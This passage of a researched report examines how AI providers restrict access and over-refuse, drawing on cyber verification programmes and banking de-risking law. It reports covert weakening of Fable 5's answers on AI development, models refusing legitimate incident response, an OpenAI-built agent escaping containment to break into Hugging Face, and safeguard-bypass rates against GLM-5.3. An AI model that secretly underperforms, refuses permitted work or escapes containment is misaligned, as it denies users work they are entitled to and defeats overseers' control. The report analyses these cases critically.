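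Companies already had programmes that gave chosen researchers access, but Longpre and colleagues considered them a poor substitute, because a company can favour people who share its views. They also had a strong impression that applicants who knew OpenAI employees did better.

OpenAI and Anthropic have since moved partway towards a safe harbour by launching bug bounties, which reward outsiders for finding ways round a model's safeguards. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and its AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, broadly welcomed the bounties, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. But a bounty normally covers only the kinds of flaw the company lists. A full safe harbour would also protect researchers studying problems the company had not listed, such as how easily a chatbot will encourage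 an eating disorder.

### Fable 5's hidden limits

A researcher can also have an account in good standing and still not get the model's best answers. When Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it disclosed in a 319-page safety document that the model would deliberately give weaker help with some requests about developing advanced AI, such as building the infrastructure used to train large models. Users would see a notice when Anthropic's safeguards blocked a cybersecurity or biology request, but not when the safeguards weakened an answer about AI development. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that Anthropic expected the limits on AI development help to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

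That is only three requests in 10,000, though people who build or study AI models would have made most of them. The secrecy was a bigger problem for research than the number of requests affected. Suppose a university lab gives Fable 5 and an older model the same 200 tasks about training AI, and Fable 5 solves fewer. The lab can't tell whether Fable 5 is worse at the work or Anthropic has weakened its answers, so it may publish a false result. If each block came with a notice, the lab could leave those tasks out and report how many there were.

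Critics objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it appalling to lose access for his work "in an under the table fashion". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy would support people who say that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the non-profit Fast AI pointed out that Anthropic could still use its best model for AI research while weakening it for everyone else. Notifying users would address Lambert's complaint about secrecy but not Howard's about unequal access.

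Anthropic apologised the next day and promised to make the limits visible. It would send flagged requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and tell the user each time. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes the company's explanation for hiding the limits. Anthropic said that users can probe a visible safeguard to find wording that gets past it, so making it robust takes time. It said it could target a hidden safeguard more narrowly and release it sooner, with very few false positives.

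Being open also had a drawback for researchers, because Anthropic warned that users might have more requests wrongly blocked while it refined the visible version. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop the whole category of refusals.

Clearer law would probably not have prevented any of this. Anthropic had defended the limits as a way to avoid helping "the actors most willing to violate" its terms of service.

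### Applying to Anthropic

The main way to get fewer refusals for security work is to join a verified-access programme. *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Anthropic's public models deliberately block most cybersecurity work. Since October 6, people who need more access can apply for one of the three tiers described in *Cyber Verification Program* (Anthropic, 2026).

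| Tier | Who can apply | Examples of permitted work | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Analysing malware, responding to a break-in, confirming that a flaw is real | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Two weeks, but currently longer because of demand |
| Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on power grids or flight systems | None |

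An individual needs a paid plan and a government photo ID, and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number, and confirms that it uses certain security measures. By default, Anthropic keeps data from everyone in the programme to look for misuse.

The requirements for Red Team Access are much stricter. A testing firm can qualify with an industry accreditation or a recent credit in its own name for finding a publicly catalogued flaw. A smaller firm with neither must have been in business for at least a year, employ at least two certified testers, and supply a client reference or redacted report from the past 12 months. Two excellent testers who started a firm in September would have to find and publish a flaw, get accredited, or wait until the following September.

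Independent researchers can apply only for Defense Access, even if they write exploits professionally. The programme also changes only the cybersecurity safeguards, so it doesn't help a safety researcher who wants to test whether a Claude model gives dangerous answers about biological viruses.

### Applying to OpenAI

OpenAI announced its own programme in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) and now calls it Daybreak. Individuals can apply only for the lower tier, Daybreak Blue, and must be at least 18, have an eligible paid plan, verify their identity, and protect their account with a physical security key. OpenAI reserves the higher tier, Daybreak Red, for organisations, with a few exceptions.

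The tiers can differ greatly. In August, OpenAI measured how often its models completed advanced cybersecurity requests, such as combining several exploits into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with ordinary safeguards and 2.0% with Blue, according to *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). A special model for Red users, GPT-5.6-Cyber, completed 95.0%.

Blue made so little difference because it removed only the filters around the model, and the model itself still refused. But the test included only advanced requests, so Blue may help much more with routine work such as analysing malware. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol keep their standard safeguards under Blue, so an independent researcher now has to choose between a newer model and fewer refusals.

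Organisations also take on legal risk. Under OpenAI's terms, a company must pay if somebody uses its access in breach of the programme's rules and a third party wins damages from OpenAI, and the usual cap on the company's liability does not apply. OpenAI may also suspend access whenever it judges that necessary for safety or its business. Longpre and colleagues wanted AI companies to protect researchers from lawsuits and suspensions, but these terms mostly protect OpenAI. A small non-profit that tests voting software might decide that it can't afford uncapped liability, even if it expects to follow the rules.

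### Wrong refusals and appeals

Anthropic acknowledged in an earlier version of its help page that it expected to "occasionally decline eligible applications incorrectly". That version had a section on appeals. In the current version, Anthropic instead invites refused applicants to reapply after seven days, preferably with stronger evidence.

Better evidence, such as a missing certificate, will not always help an organisation get access. According to the October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the company also considers the laws an organisation operates under, which the organisation can't change, and the risk that somebody could force it to hand over access. Anthropic is more cautious with organisations that mainly serve the military, intelligence agencies or the police.

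Applicants rejected by OpenAI's programme may not learn what to fix. OpenAI's support staff cannot overturn a refusal or explain the checks behind it, although some applicants get another attempt. In the forum thread *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher at a large company said they had passed the identity check but still could not get in. A staff member first replied that the programme did not support retries or appeals, then moved the case to a support ticket. Anthropic had approved the researcher instantly. A colleague on the same team had got into OpenAI's programme after several attempts on different devices, which suggests that a technical fault, rather than a deliberate refusal, kept the researcher out.

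Yasser Alenezi, a bug bounty hunter, reported in *Issue with ID/Passport Verification for TAC* that OpenAI's check of his national ID or passport kept failing and restarting. Another user registered on an Apple device after having problems with Windows and Android. OpenAI has also admitted that its own technical error led it to remove some individuals' access to Blue. It asked them to reapply, with no guarantee of approval.

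These cases show that wrong refusals happen, but people who get access without trouble seldom post about it. OpenAI reported in *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) that thousands of people in 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces were using Daybreak by September. About 200 organisations had access to Anthropic's Mythos through a separate programme in early June, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). Neither figure gives an approval rate, because both leave out unsuccessful applicants.

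Even an approval rate would not show how many refusals were mistakes. If OpenAI approved 80% of applicants, the other 20% might be mostly criminals or mostly students refused because of blurry passport photos.

### When the university has to agree as well

Some researchers win access and then need permission from their own university to use it. In *After the Award*, Lavinda (2026) looked at 15 schemes that offer academics AI models, credits or computing power. Ten met her criteria, and an AI model helped code their public terms in two separate passes.

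Lavinda had expected to find many hidden requirements that only a university could meet. There were just three across the ten schemes, and nine of the ten stated at least some of their conditions for applicants. The terms were much vaguer about what happened after somebody won:

- six schemes did not state how long the access would last;
- seven reported nothing about whether people used it or what they achieved;
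- between five and seven did not state who was responsible for misuse;
- eight or nine did not clearly establish that a winner could start the planned work without further approval from the university.

The last result is the least reliable because it includes schemes whose terms were merely unclear, and the two passes classified only five of the ten the same way.

Lavinda also followed her own case. She had won a 25-seat workspace for a scientific team at an American university, where policy required staff to contact the IT department before acquiring even free AI tools. She asked whether supervised students could use the workspace with public or unrestricted data. The system opened a ticket, but she had received no substantive reply 18 days later and still had none when she published the study.

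One case can't show how common such delays are, and Lavinda, as the person waiting, was not a neutral observer. The university may simply have had a backlog. But its policy has the features that lead firms to over-comply. It required staff to ask for approval without stating the criteria or a deadline for an answer. Like the compliance analyst in the earlier example, an IT manager risks more by approving the wrong tool than by leaving a request open.

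This delay would not appear in a company's count of the researchers it has helped. Anthropic, for example, has announced 10,000 free or discounted seats for scientific research groups, and a seat like Lavinda's counts as awarded even if nobody is allowed to use it.

### Security researchers and Chinese models

Researchers who need an answer quickly might not wait for a company to verify them. In July 2026, an AI agent built with OpenAI technology escaped its containment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face tried to use leading American models to analyse the data from the attack, but they refused because they could not tell a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu, according to *Use of Chinese AI to stop rogue OpenAI agent sparks concerns* (2026).

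This is a clear example of a lawful user moving to a less supervised model, though it is only one company. Complaints about refusals are more widespread. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders were facing high refusal rates across the most advanced models. OODA Loop's *How AI guardrails are impeding the work of offensive cybersecurity researchers*, a brief on a TechCrunch report, describes the same problem for people who study attacks. Neither account measures how many defenders or researchers have switched to Chinese models.

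A successor, GLM-5.3, can build complete cyberattacks on its own. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques never worked on Claude models with safeguards. The researchers published this for Anthropic, which has an interest in making its rival Zhipu look dangerous, but they acknowledge that GLM-5.3 can also help defenders.

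Security researchers can reasonably use an open-weight model like GLM-5.3 in place of Claude. If GLM-5.3 correctly explains how some malware works, it makes little difference that Claude would have refused. But a safety researcher who wants to know whether Claude helps people make weapons has to test Claude itself. She can study an open-weight model in more depth because she has its files, but her results may not apply to Claude. Restrictions on closed models may therefore do more lasting damage to research about those models than to ordinary cyber defence.

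### Researchers outside the United States

As worded, the June order would have required Anthropic to get a licence before letting Britain's AI Security Institute or a foreign university test Fable 5. American researchers lost access too, because Anthropic switched the model off for everyone.

Foreign researchers were at more of a disadvantage with Mythos 5. Under the exemption of June 26, an Indian engineer at a listed American company could regain access before an Indian engineer at a partner organisation in Mumbai. Ten days before the order, Anthropic had offered an earlier version of Mythos to 150 more organisations across 15 countries. The order did not cover that version, but while the order was in force, foreign organisations needed the US government's permission to move to Mythos 5.

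Some American experts feared a longer-lasting effect. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, told Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), "They've set a precedent that American models can't do defensive security research." What has happened since partly contradicts this. OpenAI expanded its verified-access programme in August, and Anthropic expanded its own in October. Both companies now help approved organisations with work that their ordinary models refuse.

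Those programmes still leave some foreign researchers dependent on decisions in Washington or at the companies' headquarters. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access together with the US government, so a European firm that tests power grids depends on both for approval. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region, and researchers in excluded regions can't apply even if they have a valid passport, a security key and ten years of experience.

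### How much does verification protect?

Companies have good reason to distrust people who claim to be defenders. In recent attacks, criminals deceived AI models by claiming to do legitimate security work, which is one reason companies hesitate to relax their safeguards.

Suppose 1,000 people ask a model for a working exploit, all claiming permission to use it, and ten are lying. The provider would help ten attackers if it believed everyone and turn away 990 defenders if it refused everyone. An identity check that passes 95% of the defenders and 10% of the attackers would let in about 940 defenders and one attacker. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why verification can be much better for researchers than a block on everyone. About 50 defenders would still be wrongly refused, and the harm would depend on how quickly they could get the mistake corrected.

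An attacker might also steal the account of somebody who has passed the check. That risk is the argument for some of the more tiresome requirements, such as OpenAI's physical keys and Anthropic's rule that API keys for Defense Access must expire within seven days. OpenAI expects its checks to reduce the risk of misuse substantially, but not to eliminate it.

Restricting a model can also give defenders time to prepare. Fasano and colleagues report that selected organisations used Anthropic's first Mythos model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a similar model. The advantage lasted only about five months, until GLM-5.3 arrived, and the vulnerabilities still had to be fixed. But defenders would have had less time if Anthropic had released Mythos to everyone from the start.

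Some tests don't need open access. A company can give a government institute a special account before it releases a model, or pay a bounty to someone who finds a weakness in a safeguard. These arrangements work well for finding flaws the company wants to fix, but they are less suitable for checking its public claims. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, complained that Anthropic had not compared Mythos with existing security tools or published its false-positive rates. In the AI Now Institute's *Safety first puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin*, she argues that the restricted release made it harder for independent experts to check the company's claims. Those experts would need to run Mythos and the existing tools on the same code, and be free to publish the results even if Anthropic disliked them.

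## Who is wrongly shut out, and on what grounds is that unfair?

When malicious users are rare, even an accurate check blocks mostly innocent people. Suppose a provider has 1,000,000 users, of whom 100 are malicious. Its check catches 90% of the malicious users and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. It therefore blocks 90 malicious users and about 10,000 innocent ones, or roughly 111 innocent users for each malicious one.

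Those 10,000 are unlikely to be a random sample. Suppose 100,000 of the users belong to a group whose documents fail the check five times as often as average. With an overall error rate of 1%, the check wrongly blocks about 5,000 of them, so a tenth of the users make up half of the people wrongly blocked. The error rate for everyone else is less than 0.6%, and a provider that looks only at its average could conclude that the check works well.

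### Who is most exposed?

No AI provider appears to have published its error rates by nationality, document type, firm size or country, so most of the evidence comes from banks, users' complaints and tests of similar technology.

The best figures on nationals of sanctioned states who live elsewhere come from a lawsuit against Bank of America. US sanctions bar banks from serving people who ordinarily live in Iran, but banks may serve an Iranian citizen who lives in San Diego. Bank of America still requires citizens of Iran and other heavily sanctioned countries to repeatedly prove that they live elsewhere. It has served 67,000 Iranian citizens since 2016, according to the appeals court's opinion in *Nia v. Bank of America, N.A.* (2026).

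During the lawsuit, the bank disclosed that it had closed or restricted the accounts of 15,000 people of Iranian heritage, according to *Bank of America is being sued for discriminating against Iranians* by the National Iranian American Council (NIAC), an advocacy group. If both figures cover the same people, more than a fifth of these customers lost some or all of their service. But "heritage" may include people who are not Iranian citizens, and some of the 15,000 may have been living in Iran. NIAC (2022) adds that banks have closed the accounts of many Iranian-American citizens who had never been to Iran, though it gives no count. For AI, the closest evidence is the complaints from Claude users with Russian or Chinese passports.

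People without the right documents can also be shut out. Anthropic accepts physical photo IDs from "most countries", which implies that it refuses some countries' IDs. Its help page also rules out digital IDs, temporary paper IDs and expired documents. An asylum seeker may be unable to renew her passport without contacting the government she fled, and a student whose wallet was stolen may have only a paper licence for a few weeks. OpenAI sometimes asks for a government ID too, and tells users in *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* that it cannot make exceptions.

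American voter ID disputes show that some groups are less likely than others to have an accepted ID. *Private Again* (2026), a law paper on AI agents and anonymity, cites an appeal court's finding that Texas's voter ID law had a discriminatory effect on minority voters. In another case it cites, the judges acknowledged a gap in who had ID but held that the gap alone did not make the requirement illegal. The gap may be smaller among people who pay for an AI subscription, because they probably have more documents than the average voter.

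Selfie checks can add errors of their own. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) tested how well eight AI models judge whether two photos show the same person. On one set of photos, the most accurate model also had the largest gap between ethnic groups, so a good average can hide large differences. In another comparison, all eight models did worst for the African group. The paper didn't test the specialised systems that AI providers use to check IDs, so it doesn't show that Anthropic's or OpenAI's checks are biased.

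There is no direct data on how many small firms lose access to AI because of customer checks. After the June order, Greenberg Traurig advised companies to map which users, business units and countries had access to the suspended models, find out whether suppliers might still be sending requests to those models, and record when access stopped. If that work costs $20,000, it comes to $4 per employee for a company with 5,000 staff and $4,000 for a company with five. The smaller company might sensibly give up the model instead.

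People in poorer countries can lose access before anyone checks them. This happened to about 400 million people in the 11 countries that only Anthropic excludes. Nobody has measured how many of them would have used Claude or what they lost. *Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?* (2025) argues that unequal access becomes unequal opportunity as AI spreads through recruitment, education and public services. The argument is plausible, but OpenAI and Google offer their own models in these 11 countries, which reduces the harm.

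Automated decisions about access might help or hurt applicants from poorer countries. *Need or Reputation?* (2026) asked language models to choose between academics from richer and poorer countries who had made otherwise identical requests for a resource. Large proprietary models favoured applicants from poorer countries, apparently because they seemed to need the resource more. Two small open-weight models favoured those from richer countries, as human gatekeepers had done in an earlier study. The country might matter less if the requests explained what the resource was for, but the study did not test this. It is unclear whether AI providers use language models to decide who gets access.

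### Employers who misread export rules

The closest legal precedent for this kind of over-compliance is a case about employment rather than customers. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 in penalties after the Justice Department found that it had discriminated against non-citizens, partly because it had not properly considered discrimination law when complying with export rules.

GM had to find out which workers could see export-controlled technology without a licence. Green-card holders can, but until at least September 2021 GM required them to show an unexpired foreign passport as a condition of employment. For almost two years, it also combined this export check with its check that new employees could legally work in the United States. As a result, it demanded specific documents from non-citizens even though the law let them choose which to show. A settlement required GM to separate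 the two checks and stop asking green-card holders for foreign passports.

Other employers went further and refused to consider some applicants. Honda Aircraft published at least 25 advertisements for jobs open only to citizens or, in some cases, to citizens and green-card holders. It had misunderstood the export rules, according to the Justice Department, and paid $44,626. Setpoint Systems paid $17,475 after a similar mistake led it to hire only citizens for professional jobs. The gun maker Aero Precision accepted green-card holders but wrongly excluded refugees and people with asylum.

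The Justice Department's *How to Avoid Immigration-Related Discrimination when Complying with U.S. Export Control Laws* (2024) explains that the export rules contain no hiring requirements. Citizens, green-card holders, refugees and people with asylum count as "U.S. persons", who can work with controlled technology at an American company without a licence. For anyone else, the employer may need to apply for one. The guidance advises employers to check only workers whose jobs involve controlled items, and to explain to them why they are asking for documents.

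The same definition matters for AI users because Commerce's June letter restricted "foreign persons", not all foreign nationals. A Syrian with refugee status in Ohio is a U.S. person, so the restriction would not have applied to her. If Anthropic had reopened Fable 5 only to Americans and green-card holders, it would have made the same mistake as Aero Precision.

These settlements show that firms sometimes pay for refusing too many people, but the amounts are small compared with the penalties for refusing too few. GM paid roughly as much for years of unlawful demands as the statutory maximum for a single export violation. An employer that compared only the possible fines would still have reason to ask for too many documents.

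The Justice Department has also dropped its best-known case, a 2023 suit against SpaceX, which had claimed that export law allowed it to hire only citizens and green-card holders. SpaceX won an order stopping the proceedings by arguing that the system of judges hearing the case was probably unconstitutional, according to Bloomberg Law's *DOJ Suit Over Alleged SpaceX Immigrant Hiring Bias Dropped* (2025). The department announced its decision to drop the suit in February 2025, as Axios' *DOJ moves to drop discrimination suit against Musk's SpaceX* (2025) reported. The law did not change, but employers may now be less afraid of breaking it.

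Even strict enforcement of the hiring law would not protect many of the people the June order affected. The law's ban on citizenship discrimination covers citizens, refugees, people with asylum and recent green-card holders, but not a French engineer on a work visa. It also has an exception for employers that must restrict who can hold a job because of a law, regulation, executive order or government contract.

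### What can a refused customer do?

A customer in the United States would have to rely on other laws. The most important is section 1981, a civil-rights law from just after the Civil War that gives everyone "within the jurisdiction of the United States" the same right to make contracts as white citizens. Congress extended it to non-citizens in 1870, largely to protect Chinese immigrants in California.

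Courts have disagreed about whether section 1981 stops private firms from refusing non-citizens. In *Duane v. Geico* (1994), the Fourth Circuit held that the law prohibited an insurer from refusing to cover an Australian permanent resident's house because he was not a US citizen. In 1987, the full Fifth Circuit had ruled against a man whose bank refused him a credit card partly because he was not a citizen. Congress has since amended section 1981 to mention private discrimination expressly, which makes the Fifth Circuit's position harder to defend. The law protects would-be parties to a contract, as the Ninth Circuit noted in *Rajaram v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2024), so it also covers people who only tried to become customers.

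A ban on all non-citizens may be easier to challenge than a ban on Russians alone. Section 1981 covers discrimination based on ancestry, but not discrimination based solely on country of origin, according to the Congressional Research Service's *42 U.S.C. § 1981's Contract Clause* (2023). The customer also has to prove that the firm discriminated intentionally and, in race cases, that it would not have refused them if not for their race. Somebody who lost an AI account after logging in from Moscow would find it hard to prove that a Russian passport was the real reason.

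California's Unruh Act goes further. It guarantees customers equal service in businesses whatever their citizenship or immigration status, and a court let non-citizens use it to sue over a refusal of online banking services, according to Seyfarth's *18th Annual Workplace Class Action Report* (2022). But in practice, customers often have less protection than these laws seem to promise. *The Customer Caste*, a law review article, found that courts have allowed many kinds of discrimination by shops, restaurants and hotels.

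A firm that refuses people because of sanctions has an additional defence. Mohammad Nia, the Iranian citizen who sued Bank of America, had sent the bank an immigration form as proof that he lived in the United States. The bank's letters wrongly listed the form as permanent proof, so he sent it again when the bank asked for new documents. He assumed the bank's next request was a mistake and ignored it, and the bank closed his account.

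In April 2026 the Ninth Circuit ruled for the bank. The main sanctions statute protects anyone who acts in good faith to comply with sanctions rules, and the judges held that this protection can cover steps the rules don't require. The Treasury's guidelines let banks treat citizenship as a risk factor, and the mistake over the form did not show bad faith. A bank can therefore check customers of some nationalities more strictly than the law requires, usually without having to pay damages. But NIAC reported that a senior Treasury official had said banks could not discriminate against groups they considered risky unless the regulations required it.

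This protection would probably help an AI provider that checked Iranian users more strictly because of sanctions. It is less certain to help with export controls, since Commerce issued the June order under a different statute. Shutting down a model for everyone is safer in this respect, because it treats no nationality worse than another. There is no evidence that this advantage influenced Anthropic.

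| Person refused | Possible legal claim | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Refugee in Texas, for a job at an AI company | Hiring law | The employer may have an order that requires the limit |
| Brazilian in Maryland, for not being a US citizen | Section 1981 | Proving the reason for the refusal |
| Iranian in California, after a sanctions check | Section 1981 or the Unruh Act | The protection for good-faith compliance |
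| Russian in New Zealand, because of a passport | Unlikely under these US laws | Section 1981 covers people within US jurisdiction |

### Is it fair to judge people by their group?

A lawful user who is shut out because of their nationality loses access for something other people might do. The best defence of this is that nationality can help indicate risk. According to The Decoder, Anthropic argues that authoritarian governments can legally compel the companies they control to share data and work with intelligence agencies. If so, even an honest manager at such a company might have no choice. The US government also expects firms to consider nationality, and the Treasury has penalised TD Bank for making too little use of information about its customers' citizenship.

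How much weight a provider should give nationality depends on what it does with that information. Suppose half of the 100 malicious users in the earlier example belong to one national group of 100,000 users. Members of that group are then five times as likely as the average user to be malicious, but 99.95% of them are still innocent.

| How the provider treats the group | Culprits stopped | Innocent people blocked | Innocent people per culprit |
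|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everyone | 50 | 99,950 | About 2,000 |
| Checks everyone, with a 1% error rate | 45 | About 1,000 | 22 |
| Checks everyone, with a 5% error rate | 45 | About 5,000 | 111 |

Nationality helps the provider decide whom to check here. Refusing the whole group would stop only five more culprits than checking its members, and would block at least 19,000 innocent people for each extra culprit. But concentrating on a riskier group has no advantage if the check also makes five times as many mistakes about its members. The provider would then block 111 innocent people for each culprit, as many as if it had checked everyone.

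Citizenship can also be a poor guide to someone's loyalties. Suppose an engineer left Iran as a child and is now a Canadian citizen. The Commerce Department would treat her as Canadian under its deemed-export rule, while the State Department, which controls military exports, would count both countries (Vedder Price, *Navigating Export Compliance and Anti-Discrimination*, 2019), even though she poses the same risk under either rule.

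*Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (Khawam and Schnabel, 2026) argues that American AI labs can keep recruiting foreign staff and protect national security by vetting them according to risk. This is a good approach for a few hundred researchers with access to a model's files, but it is less practical for customers who pay $20 a month.

The argument about government pressure is stronger for companies than for individuals. A parent company in Beijing can give orders to its subsidiary in Singapore, but the Russian government has much less control over a Russian programmer who has lived in Auckland for 15 years. It could still threaten his relatives, but for ordinary access to a chatbot, that risk seems a good reason to look more closely at suspicious use, not to refuse him because of his passport.

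### Does a refused user deserve a reason?

People who lose an account without an explanation cannot correct a mistake or find out whether the firm treated them unfairly. Bank of America closed Nia's account before explaining to him, by phone, that he could not use the same form twice. If its letters had explained this clearly, he would have had a chance to send something else.

Users of the most capable AI models have few alternatives if a provider turns them away. This weakens the defence a provider might offer, that a private firm may choose its customers and does not owe them reasons. The defence is stronger for a landscape gardener who turns down a job, because most people can easily find another gardener and few would want a court to review every such decision.

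The defence is also weaker when officials have pressed the firm to refuse someone. A group of users could challenge a government ban in court, but if officials instead persuade a provider to exclude them voluntarily, the users may face a company that says it chose freely and officials who deny having made any decision.

Providers have a better argument for keeping secret some of their reasons for denying access, similar to Anthropic's defence of Fable 5's hidden limits. If a provider tells a thief that it noticed 40 accounts using the same bank card, he will use different cards next time. But this does not justify hiding every reason. Telling a user that her passport has expired hardly helps an attacker, because the provider already states on its help page that passports must be valid.

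Cost is a weaker reason to refuse reviews than it may seem. If all 10,000 wrongly blocked users in the first example asked for one, and each took half an hour of staff time at $50 an hour, the reviews would cost $250,000, or 25 cents for each of the provider's million users. The 90 culprits could also ask for a review, and staff would probably let a few back in. Whether that is acceptable depends on what they could do with the model. It would be tolerable if they were spammers, but not if they were trying to make a biological weapon.

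### Should a few people pay for everyone's security?

Stopping 90 malicious users may protect millions of people, including many who have never used the model, but much of the loss falls on the 10,000 innocent users who lose access. If each of them loses $300 a year in value, as in the earlier example of the closed accounts, the total is $3 million a year, which would be $3 each if it were shared among all the provider's users.

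Some unevenness is unavoidable, because a provider cannot restrict a dangerous ability without affecting people who have a lawful use for it. In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) defend unequal access, arguing that access should narrow as systems become more capable and dangerous. They would let anyone use limited educational models, even anonymously. More capable models would require registration and identity checks, and the most capable would go only to vetted organisations with a legitimate need. They also warn against locking down low-risk systems out of fear of the most advanced ones.

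This is a good defence of stricter checks on a model that can attack a power grid. Tiering also limits what a wrongly refused user loses, since she could still use a less capable model. But a five-person security firm may need the most capable model as much as a large bank does, and it has less time and money to prove that it qualifies. A tiered system can therefore burden small firms disproportionately, even if every tier is sensible.

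The size of the danger does not determine who should bear the cost of the check. If one of the 90 culprits would have caused $100 million of damage, the check is clearly worth having even if it costs innocent users $3 million. But it would be just as effective if the provider charged everyone slightly more and spent the money on correcting its mistakes. Airports do something similar. When a scanner goes off, staff search the passenger again rather than banning them from flying, and other passengers help pay for this through their fares and wait slightly longer in the queue.

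## How can access rules be written so that firms do not overshoot?

An appeal helps people only after a firm has refused them, so it would be better if firms refused fewer lawful customers. Governments have been trying to get banks to do this since at least 2014. Telling banks to be reasonable seems to have achieved very little, and the remedies with the best evidence changed what the law allowed or required.

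### Official statements

In October 2014 the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) warned banks against "the wholesale cutting loose of entire classes of customer". On August 30, 2016, the US Treasury tried to reassure banks with a statement on correspondent banking, which the law firm Steptoe called cold comfort. The Treasury explained that the heaviest penalties had generally followed years of serious, often deliberate violations. But it also reminded banks that they might have to ask a foreign bank about the activity behind its payments, without specifying when they had to ask or how much checking was enough.

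Banks kept dropping correspondent banks until at least 2019. *‘De-Risking’, De-Banking and Denials of Bank Services* argues that huge fines cancelled out any good the statements did. Supervisors also rarely asked banks to justify a refusal, so banks assumed that nobody much minded. The statements may still have prevented some closures, since nobody knows how many there would have been without them.

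US regulators were more specific about charities. The 2014 edition of their examiners' manual implied that all non-profits were high-risk customers. In 2021 the regulators rewrote the chapter on non-profits to state that banks are "neither prohibited nor discouraged" from serving them, and that the law does not require banks to collect information about individual donors or recipients of aid.

Four years later, the Charity & Security Network asked 20 US non-profits whether access to banking had changed since 2016. Ten were unsure, seven had noticed no change, three reported better access and one reported worse. The three credited Treasury licences and guidance for aid work, and one credited changes to FATF's standard on non-profits. Nine of the 20 had received no explanation for a bank's restrictions. A sample of 20 is too small to measure progress, and organisations with problems have more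 reason to answer an advocacy group's survey. Still, if access had recovered widely, more than a handful should have noticed.

### Licences and the UN exemption for aid

A general licence is a government's standing permission to do something its sanctions would otherwise forbid. Anyone who meets the conditions can rely on it without applying. In December 2022, the UN Security Council created a similar exemption from UN asset freezes with Resolution 2664, which allows payments and goods needed for humanitarian aid. It covers UN agencies and certain other aid organisations, which must make reasonable efforts to keep sanctioned groups from benefiting. The US Treasury issued matching general licences the same month.

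Charities could show these permissions to a nervous bank. CSIS's *Safeguarding Humanitarian Action* describes a bank that was holding back payments for aid work in Yemen. The charity's staff met the bank's compliance chief, took him through the resolution and the US licences, and got the payment approved.

*Safeguarding Humanitarian Action from the Unintended Effects of Sanctions* (Debarre, 2024) gives the best numbers available. The Norwegian Refugee Council, a large aid organisation, recorded 40% fewer bank investigations of its payments in the months after the resolution, but by November 2023 it was reporting a 300% rise in de-risking. If both figures measure the same thing, and the rise started from the lower level, 100 investigations would have become 60 and later 240. CSIS connects the rise to new outbreaks of conflict, and Debarre also suspects some correspondent banks' practices.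 The exemption was in force throughout, so it evidently could not stop banks from becoming more cautious when a war began.

Other assessments disagree about the overall effect. A UN special rapporteur judged in November 2024 that de-risking and over-compliance had become less common, according to Scoop. Stimson Center's *The Limits of UN Security Council Resolution 2664* reports that fear of fines still keeps firms from selling to aid agencies even where the resolution allows it. The Global Observatory's *One Year On* (2023) cautions that improvements are hard to attribute to the resolution alone. Payment delays can endanger aid workers. In Devex's *Debanking has spurred armed groups to storm charities, says new report*, an aid worker describes unpaid local suppliers coming to field offices and demanding their money at gunpoint.

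Banks may need more time to adjust to exemptions. One aid organisation told Debarre that a humanitarian exemption from the Somalia sanctions, which dates from 2010, had only recently changed how firms behaved. The Security Council may have slowed this adjustment by limiting the new exemption to two years for sanctions on ISIL and al-Qaida, because a bank has little reason to rebuild its procedures around a permission that may expire. The Council removed that limit in December 2024 with Resolution 2761 (The Global Observatory, *An Indefinite Humanitarian Carve-out for the ISIL/al-Qaida UN Sanctions Regime*, 2024).

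Some countries had feared that terrorists would exploit the exemption. Debarre found no reported evidence that it had led to aid being diverted, though successful diversion may go unreported. She also suggests that governments use letters of comfort to promise banks that they won't pursue them over specified aid payments and will reduce the penalty for an accidental breach. This proposal has no results to judge yet.

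### A right to an account

The EU (2014) went further by giving consumers a right to a basic payment account. Each member state must make sure that enough banks offer one to serve every consumer in the country. A bank can still refuse an account if opening it would break money-laundering law.

Banks opened nearly two million of these accounts in 2023, according to A&O Shearman's *EC publishes second report on assembling payment account data under PAD*. This is the largest figure for any of the remedies, but it doesn't show how many of the account holders would otherwise have had no account. Rejection rates vary between countries, and money laundering is a common reason for rejection.

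Finance Watch (2024), a non-profit, had people pose as bank customers because there was hardly any hard data on who still lacked a basic account. It was particularly concerned about refugees, asylum seekers and homeless people, who often lack the documents a bank wants. It concluded that vulnerable people still could not easily get a basic account (Euronews, 2024). About three in ten Romanians over 15 had no account in 2021, but some of them may never have asked for one.

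The right is a useful precedent mainly because a bank that refuses too many people, like one that accepts too many, may now be breaking the law. However, it covers only consumers, so it doesn't help a charity or a money-transfer firm.

### Two recent changes

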